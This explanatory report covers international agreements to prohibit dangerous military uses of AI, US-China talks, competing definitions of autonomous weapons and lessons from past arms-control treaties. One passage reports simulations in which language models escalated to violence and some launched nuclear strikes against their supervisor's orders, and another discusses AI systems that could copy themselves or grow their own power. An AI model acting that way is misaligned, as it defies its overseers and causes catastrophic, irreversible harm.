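# International agreements to prohibit dangerous uses of AI, and the obstacles to agreeing them with China

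## What an agreement on dangerous AI uses is, and what it has to do

An international agreement on dangerous uses of AI is a promise between governments not to use AI in certain ways, such as letting software decide whether to launch nuclear weapons or deploying weapons that choose human targets without human supervision. Diplomats have discussed such agreements at United Nations meetings in Geneva for more than ten years, and the United States and China have also discussed them directly in the last few years.

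On November 20, 2026, the day after Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions and reports a much vaguer request from Xi that AI always remain under human control. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

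So it is hard to say what the two presidents promised. They left open five questions that any agreement of this kind has to answer.

1. What does it forbid? Bessent's wording, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* carried in full, slides from "any military decisions" to "major military actions" within one sentence. Those are far apart. An autonomous weapon (one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention) would break the wide version every time it hit a truck, and might never break the narrow one. "Involved" is loose too. It could describe a general who spends an hour on the evidence, or a lieutenant who clicks "approve" forty times a night.
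2. Whom does it bind? Two presidents, on Bessent's account. Russia is not a party, and neither are the companies that build most AI models. Whether the next president inherits a spoken promise is anyone's guess.
3. What form does it take? Here, an official's remarks on television. The leaders were able to put things on paper when they wanted to: Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) describes a written declaration by China, Russia and the United States, released in Shenzhen on the day of the meeting, that nobody can win a nuclear war.
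4. How would anyone know whether a party is keeping it? Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved* pointed out.
5. What follows a breach? Neither government has named a consequence. A government that breaks its word may still lose face, but only if somebody notices.

### Kinds of limit and kinds of promise

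A prohibited use is an application of AI that states agree not to carry out, whether or not they are allowed to own the technology behind it. The clearest example between the United States and China is from November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries keep their warheads and their AI, and the only use they rule out is giving AI control over that decision.

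A capability limit, by contrast, restricts building or possessing a kind of AI system, whatever the owner means to do with it. One example is a cap on the compute (processing power, counted here in arithmetic operations) that a developer may use to train a model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss such rules in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper written mostly at the research organisation RAND. They caution that even if inspectors could prove that a developer stayed under the cap, someone would still have to show that doing so prevents the harm that prompted the cap.

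Negotiators face a trade-off between banning dangerous uses of AI and capping training. A ban targets the harm directly, but inspectors have little to measure. They can measure compliance with a cap, but the amount of training is only a proxy for the harm, so a cap also restricts hospitals, banks and anyone else with a large model and no interest in war. People use "arms control" for both approaches. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines AI arms control as limits on the development and deployment of dangerous military applications, which covers both.

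The Lima promise is also a political commitment, a public promise between governments that creates no legal obligation, although both sides did put it in writing. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House statement and notes that an official Chinese summary echoed it. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

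A legally binding instrument is a treaty or protocol that places obligations under international law on the states that ratify it. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, has several such protocols, including ones on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026), but none on autonomous weapons. In November 2026 its members gave a group of experts two years to write an instrument on them, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

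Making an agreement legally binding is worthwhile, but it doesn't make the agreement permanent. The New START treaty, which capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, was legally binding, and it expired in February 2026.

New START also shows that legal form and number of parties are separate choices. It was bilateral (between two states) and binding, while the Shenzhen declaration on nuclear war had three parties and was political. The CCW is multilateral, with 128 parties, and decides by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* describes what happens under this rule when around 100 countries want binding rules and a few large military powers don't. Two leaders can agree on a one-sentence commitment in an afternoon, but all other states remain free to do what those two have given up.

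Verification means the ways one party finds out whether another is keeping an agreement. Without it, each side relies on trust or on what its spies learn. The Lima promise included no verification. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, is at the other extreme. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, and Fujimoto and Benz recount that the two looked identical from the outside. Experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons coming off their warheads, so inspectors could check a missile without much disruption to the base.

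Some agreements on AI don't restrict any use of it. One example is the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Either government could use it to warn the other about a serious AI event. Specialists call this a confidence-building measure, and it may prevent a misunderstanding.

### Why a state would limit itself

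A government can have a reason to accept limits on its own actions even when it faces a rival. The standard argument for this goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, whom Fujimoto and Benz cite. He argued that one side's loss in war is not always the other's gain, so even enemies can find outcomes that both prefer.

A toy calculation shows how this works and what makes it difficult. Two rival states can each hand a step of military decision-making to AI. Doing so gives a state a speed advantage that raises its score by 3 points and reduces its rival's by 3. Each automated system also creates a risk of accidental war, which makes both states lose 2 points. If neither state automates, both score zero. If only one does, it scores 1 and its rival scores −5. If both do, the speed advantages cancel out, the risks add up, and each state scores −4.

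Each government does better by automating, whatever its rival does. It gets plus 1 instead of zero if the rival holds back, and minus 4 instead of minus 5 if the rival automates. So both automate and end up at minus 4, when they could both have had zero by holding back. An agreement is a way to get back to zero, but each side will sign only if it believes the other will comply, because a side that holds back alone gets minus 5, the worst outcome.

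If the harm from the risk were 4 instead of 2, automating would be a bad idea even for a state that thinks only of itself. That may be why both sides were able to make the nuclear promise in Lima. Letting software make a launch decision offers a modest gain and a chance of catastrophe, so each side probably gave up something it did not much want. Promises are harder to get for uses where the military advantage is large and the danger looks tolerable, and a state also has the most reason to break those promises.

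The advantage is real. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an adversary does. The Pentagon's plan for linking its forces across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace relies on AI for the same purpose, and Fujimoto and Benz note that the plan includes bringing in nuclear command and communications. Liao also worries that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations unless someone has specified which decisions people must make.

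There is less evidence on the size of the danger. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment in which five language models, including GPT-4, played national decision-makers with options ranging from trade deals to nuclear strikes. All five escalated early, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. A 2025 follow-up with twelve newer models found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These are simulations with models that are now well out of date, and no army is known to let language models make its command decisions. The results are a reason to worry about accidents, but they don't provide a reliable figure for the toy calculation.

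Some dangers come from outside the rivalry. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI system that would make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. If such a system is available from either country, the other achieves little by being cautious and falls behind its rival. Both governments would gain from a common rule, but neither gains much from following it alone, which is the basis of the paper's case for verification.

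### Why AI is harder to limit than a missile

AI has almost none of the properties that make missiles convenient to write a treaty about. Missiles are large and built in factories, satellites can photograph them, and inspectors can count them and recount them later.

One reason an agreement on dangerous AI uses is hard to verify is that AI is software. The same drone may wait for an operator's permission to fire or fire without it, depending on a setting that the owner can change after the inspector leaves. Fujimoto and Benz observe that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that trained experts can repeat against an agreed standard, and that AI has no equivalent. Researchers are trying to infer a model's behaviour from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

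AI is also dual-use, with both civilian and military uses. So is nuclear technology, but it has a rough dividing line, because power stations run on low-enriched uranium and bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination, compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and concludes that AI has no such line. It calls restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI "structurally impossible", since the two are the same technology in different settings.

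This argument is strong against capability limits, because a model that finds damaged crops in satellite pictures can probably learn to find tanks. It is much weaker against bans on particular uses. The Lima promise left civilian AI alone, since civilian users such as hospitals don't launch missiles. But the argument does mean that a ban on a use can't rely on keeping the underlying technology out of reach.

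*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that making a bomb takes rare materials and a lot of infrastructure, whereas AI models spread easily once somebody has released their weights, the trained numbers that make a model work. A government can dismantle an enrichment plant, but nobody can recall a file from every computer that has downloaded it, so a limit on a model's capabilities only works if it takes effect before the weights are released.

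Private companies competing for the lead build most AI, whereas states ran the early nuclear programmes. Fujimoto and Benz take this contrast from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. A government that signs an agreement therefore has to impose it on firms with commercial reasons to resist. Those firms' products may also change several times during negotiations.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that critics raise most of these differences and one more, that people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing in part that finding out which nuclear policies would fail for AI is useful in itself.

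Training the most advanced models is the part of AI that outsiders have the best chance of observing, because it takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually monitor computing on that scale, though much of the equipment this would require does not exist yet. Their proposals deliberately exclude smaller-scale computing. A finished model that guides a drone may need very little hardware, so this monitoring would miss many of the uses that governments want to forbid.

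### Why the United States and China matter most

American companies make the strongest AI models, and Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Xi and Trump both describe the two countries as leaders in AI. At the White House in September 2026, Xi called them "leading nations in artificial intelligence" with a responsibility to keep it under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in November that Trump ranked the United States first and China second, with no other leading players.

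A limit on the most capable AI systems would achieve little unless both the United States and China signed. The strongest models are American, and if China stayed out, its developers could go on releasing open-weight models to the whole world.

An agreement between only the United States and China would leave out more of the relevant actors on weapons. Russia and Israel joined the United States in opposing a quick start on binding rules in Geneva, according to Khaama Press, and weapons with autonomous functions have already raised concern in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The UN human rights office has warned that, without a ban, autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations, which a US-China agreement would not bind.

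## Choosing what to prohibit and how to define it

Governments that want an agreement have to choose a use of AI to prohibit and define it precisely enough that each would recognise it when the other did it. Scientists, campaigners and diplomats have proposed five main candidates: AI control of nuclear launch, autonomous weapons, AI help with weapons of mass destruction and major cyberattacks, mass surveillance and social scoring, and systems that could escape human control.

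The Global Call for AI Red Lines covers all five. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including former heads of state and well-known AI researchers. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning things that no AI should do or that nobody should do with AI, and to enforce them. The organisers gave examples but no fixed list. That made the call easy to sign, but it left governments with the hard task of choosing what to prohibit.

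Governments are going to miss the target. In early December 2026 they had no such agreement. The closest thing was the plan to write rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva, which runs through 2027 and 2028 according to Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*. In the week of the launch, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. Trump has since announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, so the United States may object more to the UN than to limits themselves.

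### Nuclear launch

In a 2022 paper for the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement China and the United States made in Lima in 2024 covers only the decision itself.

If early-warning software shows a president a 97% chance that missiles are on their way, with eight minutes until they land, the president still decides how to respond, so the Lima promise holds. But the software has largely determined that decision. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) warns that faster processing shortens the time for human judgement. A ban that also covered early warning would address this danger, but it would be much harder to get because every nuclear power wants earlier and better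 warning.

### Weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks

The best-known wording for such prohibitions comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, a group including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of computing's Turing Award, agreed that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. They also agreed that none should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.

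The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions already forbid states to make these weapons, whatever tools they use, and the United States and China belong to both. A new promise not to design a biological weapon with AI would therefore add little. The bigger gap is that a company's model could give a terrorist step-by-step instructions for making one. Closing that gap requires a capability limit, which restricts what models can do or who can get them and is much harder to negotiate.

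Officials in the United States and China acknowledged the danger in statements from September 2025, neither of which proposed a joint ban. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, which would add a new use of AI without restricting existing ones. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks of AI.

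Cyberattacks look like a worse candidate for prohibition. In 2015 UN members, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary norm against attacks that damage another state's critical infrastructure. American agencies have since accused Chinese state hackers of gaining lasting access to US infrastructure networks, which China denies, and China has accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into its national time service. Adding a specific reference to AI to the norm wouldn't help settle such disputes, because the victim often can't prove who launched an attack, let alone whether a person or a model wrote the code.

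### Surveillance and social scoring

The 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, has the plainest wording. It states that AI systems should not be used for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". UNESCO's 193 member states, including China, adopted it, but it is not binding, and China runs one of the world's largest networks of police cameras. The United States was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

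Washington has shown little appetite for a ban of its own. When the AI company Anthropic sought contract terms against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon insisted on access for "any lawful use", as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) recounts. (The institute studies the law of war at West Point, the US military academy.)

The European Union has gone furthest in turning these ideas into law. The list of banned practices in its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers:

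- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- manipulation that causes significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from a personality profile alone
- scraping faces from the internet or camera footage to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or school
- sorting people by race, religion or politics from their biometric data
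- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions.

American and Chinese firms that sell in Europe have to comply with the EU AI Act. But the Act exempts military, defence and national security uses, which a US-China agreement would mainly cover.

The reasons rivals have for limiting themselves also apply poorly to surveillance. China gains very little security if American police give up facial recognition, and the United States gains just as little if Chinese police do. A ban would benefit each country's own residents, who aren't part of the negotiations.

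### Systems that could escape human control

The Beijing scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They also said that no system should act to unduly increase its own power.

China's government uses similar but more general language. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for AI to always remain under human control, and Xi repeated the idea to Trump in 2026. Both governments also signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, which warns of serious harm from AI that people fail to control. The declaration commits them to study the problem but does not prohibit anything.

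This candidate probably concerns the largest harm, but it is also the most vaguely defined. Two laboratories could disagree in good faith about whether a model has improved itself when engineers use it to write training code for its successor, and whether an engineer clicking "approve" counts as explicit human approval. The proposal would also limit a capability rather than ban a use.

### Autonomous weapons: ban some, regulate the rest

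Diplomats have done far more drafting on autonomous weapons than on any other use of AI. In late August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that machines targeting people autonomously would cross a moral red line, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, called such targeting morally repugnant, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

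Most proposals would now ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Julien Thöni, president of the November 2026 conference, described the next two years' work in the same way. States are to sort the weapons that can be prohibited under international humanitarian law (the law of war) from those that can only be regulated, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

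The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those with unpredictable effects. For all others, Al Bayan explains, it wants limits on the targets, the area and the time a weapon stays active, plus an effective way to switch it off. The ICRC argues for the ban on targeting people partly because soldiers can surrender. A soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands becomes unlawful to attack within seconds, and recognizing this requires an understanding of the gesture and the situation. A News reports a similar demand from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, which would also ban any autonomous weapon that humans cannot meaningfully control. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states have proposed a protocol that would likewise ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

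China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) also divides these weapons into two tiers, but draws the line elsewhere. A treaty could ban "unacceptable" weapons, while each country would choose its own rules for "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous as long as humans can suspend them at any time. China supports a binding treaty only "when conditions are ripe", which the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) takes to mean after states agree on definitions and scope. The United States and Russia want no new ban because they consider the existing law of war sufficient.

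The value of agreeing on two tiers therefore depends on what goes into the upper one, and the experts' drafts put rather little there. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the working draft of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, prohibited using them to attack civilians, which is already a war crime with any weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) criticized the prohibitions for largely repeating existing law, and called for specific bans on weapons that target people and on those that inherently lack human control.

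The draft also let states keep a small number of autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully, for training and for developing countermeasures. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair borrowed this exception from the treaty on cluster munitions. Critics pointed out that the chair had left out that treaty's reporting and transparency duties. Without them, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a state was keeping the weapons only for the permitted purposes.

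The version that states adopted in September 2026 keeps restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law of war. But according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it drops the references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

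For much of the drafting, the boundary between the tiers depended on this phrase. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2024 draft would have banned autonomous weapons that operate without it.

Judgement here means a person's assessment that an attack would be lawful, for example that the target is military and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. Control means the measures that keep the weapon within that assessment, such as a boundary it can't cross or a time after which it shuts down. "Context-appropriate" means that the amount and timing of both depend on the situation. A gun protecting a ship in open sea might need less judgement and control than a drone over a town.

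One of the chair's questions to delegates, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, was whether a person could exercise judgement and control indirectly, before the weapon picks a target. The ICRC's answer is close to yes. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the September debate, records the ICRC's view that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, and not necessarily the weapon itself. Under this view, a commander might comply by sending a drone that recognises only tanks into an empty stretch of desert for half an hour.

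Other states worried that the phrase required more than that. Israel thought it could be read as requiring continuous supervision. Singapore objected to a proposed addition requiring that humans remain able to act on their judgement throughout an operation. It gave the example of air defence, where a missile arrives within seconds and no operator has time to intervene meaningfully. This is a good argument against any rule that requires a person to approve every shot.

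In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" altogether and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. According to the Lieber Institute's summary, the US reasoned that no single threshold fits every weapon and mission, and that a fixed one would hamper American forces against enemies who ignore it. US officials add that talk of controlling machines can obscure commanders' responsibility. "Good faith" would be familiar to lawyers, but it shifts attention from what the weapon did to what the officer sincerely believed, which a foreign government would struggle to check.

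The final text reorders the wording to "control and human judgment", so "human" now applies only to "judgment". Portugal had argued that control must be human. Britain replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a military uses. The new order makes it easier to count a software boundary on a drone's map as control. According to the United Nations' machine transcript of one session, Türkiye said for the record that the text should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control.

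### Three definitions applied to three systems

States have also disagreed about which weapons they are discussing, and official definitions give very different answers for the same machine.

Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the five characteristics in the paper that China gave the CCW in April 2018:

1. Lethality. The 2022 version specifies a sufficient lethal payload and the means to use it.
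2. Autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

China's 2022 paper makes explicit that the ban it has in mind is for weapons with all five.

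The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated, even if an operator supervises it and can override it. A weapon that only engages targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban any category of weapon, but it requires senior officials to review many autonomous ones.

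The Group of Governmental Experts' 2026 text describes a weapon, or several working together, that can identify, select and engage a target with force without human intervention. In a session transcribed by the United Nations, the group's chair said that this depends on what the system can do, whatever its designers built it for. The chair also said that a weapon is excluded if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation. It is still covered if they name only a class of targets and the weapon chooses within that class.

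The US Navy's Phalanx gun is an automatic missile defence for ships. Its crew can set it to track and shoot at incoming missiles without human approval. It falls outside China's definition because the crew can stop it, it fires only at certain incoming objects, and it doesn't learn. Under the US directive, it is an autonomous weapon supervised by an operator, though such defences of crewed ships are exempt from the senior review.

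The 2026 text probably covers these guns too, since they pick targets from a class. *Stopping Killer Robots* (Sauer, 2016) gives the best argument for excluding them, which is that they are "automatic", repeating programmed actions against objects within tight limits. But the chair's reading depends on what a weapon can do and leaves no obvious room for that distinction, and Singapore used air defence as its example of an autonomous weapon. Some doubt remains over the word "lethal", which China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control.

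Another example is a loitering drone that circles over a valley, compares what its camera sees with stored images of tanks, and dives on the first match. It is lethal and arguably autonomous, but China's ban would not cover it, because its operator can call it off until the last few seconds, it looks specifically for tanks, and it does not learn while operating. The US directive and the 2026 text both cover it. The drone's owner might get around both by changing the orders, even though the hardware and the explosion may be identical. An order to "attack any tank in this valley" leaves the choice to the drone, while "attack the column our scouts found at the bridge" means that people chose the group.

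The last system is software that recommends targets to an officer, who approves or rejects each one. None of the three definitions covers it, because a person decides whether to strike. That person's review can be cursory. The Lieber Institute describes accounts that Lavender, an Israeli system, generated tens of thousands of potential targets in Gaza, and that operators often spent about twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike. Israel's military disputes such accounts. If they are right, Lavender had more influence over who died than the drone in the valley would, yet no autonomous-weapons ban would cover it.

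| System | China's 2018 paper | US Directive 3000.09 | 2026 expert text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's automatic missile defence | Not covered | Covered, but exempt from senior review | Probably covered |
| Loitering drone that picks its own target | Not covered | Covered | Covered, unless people chose the specific group of targets |
| Software that recommends targets to an officer | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
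| What follows if a weapon is covered | A possible ban | Design and testing rules, often senior review | A possible ban or regulation, if states agree on an instrument |

China's definition covers nothing in the table because a weapon has to meet every condition, so each added condition narrows the ban. The experts faced a milder version of this problem in January 2026, when the chair put "identify" back alongside "select and engage". Acheson reports that some observers feared the extra verb would let weapons fall outside the definition.

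The last three of China's conditions narrow its proposed ban the most. Hardly any general wants a weapon that can't be stopped, kills regardless of target and develops in ways its makers don't expect. Kania thinks the Chinese military wants one even less than most, given how much it values centralised control. China could therefore sign its own ban without cancelling any programmes. In 2018, its delegates called for a ban that would apply only to use. On the same day, its air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

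The 2022 version also leaves some weapons in neither category. Without its call-off link, the loitering drone would still hunt only tanks and learn nothing, so it would lack two of the five characteristics and wouldn't be "unacceptable". But it wouldn't be "acceptable" either, because that category requires that humans can suspend the weapon at any time. A treaty would have to classify it, and that decision would disadvantage someone.

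China's 2022 paper defends starting with a narrow prohibition by arguing that the technology is dual-use, that broader discussions bring more disagreement, and that general bans could weaken legitimate defence and peaceful uses. It also presents the five characteristics as a minimum list and asks for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, so there is some room to negotiate.

The United States avoids this problem differently, by defining the technology broadly but prohibiting nothing that the definition covers. The expert text combines a broad definition with prohibitions that mostly repeat existing law. A broad definition therefore doesn't show that an agreement is strict, and negotiators should check what obligations the definition triggers before arguing over its wording.

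### Tests of a workable prohibition

A prohibition needs a clear line, and a practical test is whether officers from two rival armies would classify the same machine the same way. A rule that software may not order a nuclear launch would do well on this test. A ban on weapons that target people would do fairly well, although the officers might disagree about weapons that target crewed vehicles such as tanks. A ban on AI that improves itself would do badly, as would the standard "context-appropriate", which is meant to allow different answers.

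States must also be able to do without whatever they agree to ban. A ban on letting software order a nuclear launch meets this condition, as the Lima promise showed. A ban on ships' missile defences would not, and states should keep them, since those guns protect crews and mostly shoot at objects. Autonomous drones are the difficult case, because a drone that can finish its attack after the enemy jams its radio link is very valuable. InfoCom cites reports that Russia and Ukraine are already testing fleets of autonomous drones. Banning only those that hunt people would take away less, but the states with the most advanced weapons would still notice the loss.

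Finally, others have to be able to recognise a breach. Investigators can rarely tell from a wrecked drone who or what chose its target, though they would learn more if it had chased a moving person without a working link to an operator. A nuclear command system is even harder to judge because rivals can't inspect it, so the candidate that does best on clarity and cost does badly here.

These tests conflict. A ban using China's definition would take away almost nothing of military value, so it would prevent little. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would protect far more lives, but it would require the United States, China and Russia to give up weapons they may want. Nuclear launch is still the stronger candidate for a first agreement between the United States and China, with "informing" added to the Lima wording if both sides will accept it.

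## Testing an arms-control precedent before relying on it

There have been so many weapons bans that anyone can find one to support the conclusion they started with. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite the landmine treaty of 1997. Sceptics prefer to cite Pope Innocent II's 1139 ban on using crossbows against Christians, after which the crossbow still came into widespread use within a few decades.

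A past treaty is a fair guide to AI only if the conditions that made it work or fail also apply to the AI use in question. Four conditions matter most:

- Military value. The more a weapon helps to win wars, the more a state gives up by signing and the more it gains by cheating.
- Visibility. If rivals can see each other build or use the weapon, they don't need much trust.
- The number of actors able to make it. Each capable state that stays outside gives the members a reason to leave.
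- Civilian dependence. If ordinary industry needs the same technology, a limit costs more and a cheat has somewhere to hide.

A treaty that differs on these points can be very successful and still offer a negotiator little guidance. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned weapons on the moon, and no state has put any there. But no state had much use for weapons there, whereas many want drones.

### What the successful agreements had in common

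In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Lamberth compared attempts to control weapons, from ancient Hindu law to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. They counted an attempt as successful if states held back in practice, whatever those states had signed. Of the 44 entries in their summary, they rated 25 as successful or mostly successful. Six failed, and six more worked for a while and then lapsed or collapsed. The other seven had mixed results, fell behind the technology or are too old to judge.

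They attribute the differences to how much states wanted a limit and how workable it was. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and military value usually matters more. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than poison gas, but states have mostly given up gas, while nine have kept nuclear weapons. Gas has some military value, since even the threat of it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, but not enough to outweigh the suffering it causes and the fear that the enemy will reply in kind.

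A workable limit needs a clear line that armies can stick to in war, a way to see whether others are complying, and preferably few parties. Scharre and Lamberth found that outright bans do better than rules on how to use a weapon. In the 1930s, for example, naval powers agreed that a submarine had to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. A submarine has no room for the crew and is easy to sink while it waits on the surface, so the rule collapsed in wartime. Only three entries in the summary are classed as regulating use. The rules on submarines and mines failed, and those on incendiary weapons had mixed results.

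That is a problem for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, because most proposals there would ban a few weapons and regulate the use of the rest. The required amount of human judgement would also vary with the context, so the rule would not draw a clear line. Complicated rules did work in the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, but those had two parties and applied in peacetime.

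Whether an agreement was legally binding made little or no difference. Six of the entries had no legal force, including the two superpowers' unspoken restraint on neutron bombs, and none of them failed. The comparison is a bit unfair, though, because failed unwritten understandings rarely leave a record.

Fear of retaliation mattered much more. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that they would stop observing the 1925 ban on gas warfare if an enemy broke it. Bashar al-Assad could gas Syrians who could not retaliate in kind. If AI weapons follow this pattern, a ban on using them may hold between the American and Chinese armed forces but do little to protect a militia or a besieged city.

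The success rate of 25 out of 44 is not a reliable estimate of the odds of an AI agreement. The successes include separate entries for the moon, Antarctica and the seabed, where few military leaders wanted to fight. The study also can't show how many states would have held back without a treaty. Because it dates from 2022, it still lists the limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons as a success.

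### Six treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the treaty and then built a huge secret weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Moscow blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the real cause but couldn't prove it. A senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Scharre and Lamberth rate the treaty "generally successful, with some exceptions", which is generous because the Soviet Union was one of its founders. The case shows that a state can hide a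 large violation for many years when weapons work looks like civilian work and the ban has no inspections.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, provides for inspections. Members declare their weapons and the relevant parts of their chemical industry, and staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit both. They have verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, the last of them in the United States in 2023. The system could not stop Syria, which joined in 2013, from hiding part of its arsenal and continuing to use chemical weapons. Still, this treaty is the best evidence that inspectors can work inside a large civilian industry. It helps inspectors a great deal by listing the chemicals to look for and the quantities that matter, but nobody has written an equivalent list for AI.

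Members of the CCW banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had fielded them. Campaigners like this case because it shows that states can forbid a weapon in advance, and the United States, China and Russia have all joined the ban. But it covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily and do much the same job on the battlefield. So a ban is easier to get if it leaves armies a good substitute. An army that gave up drones that can finish an attack on their own when their radio link is jammed would have a weaker substitute. It could fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't block, but the cable limits their range.

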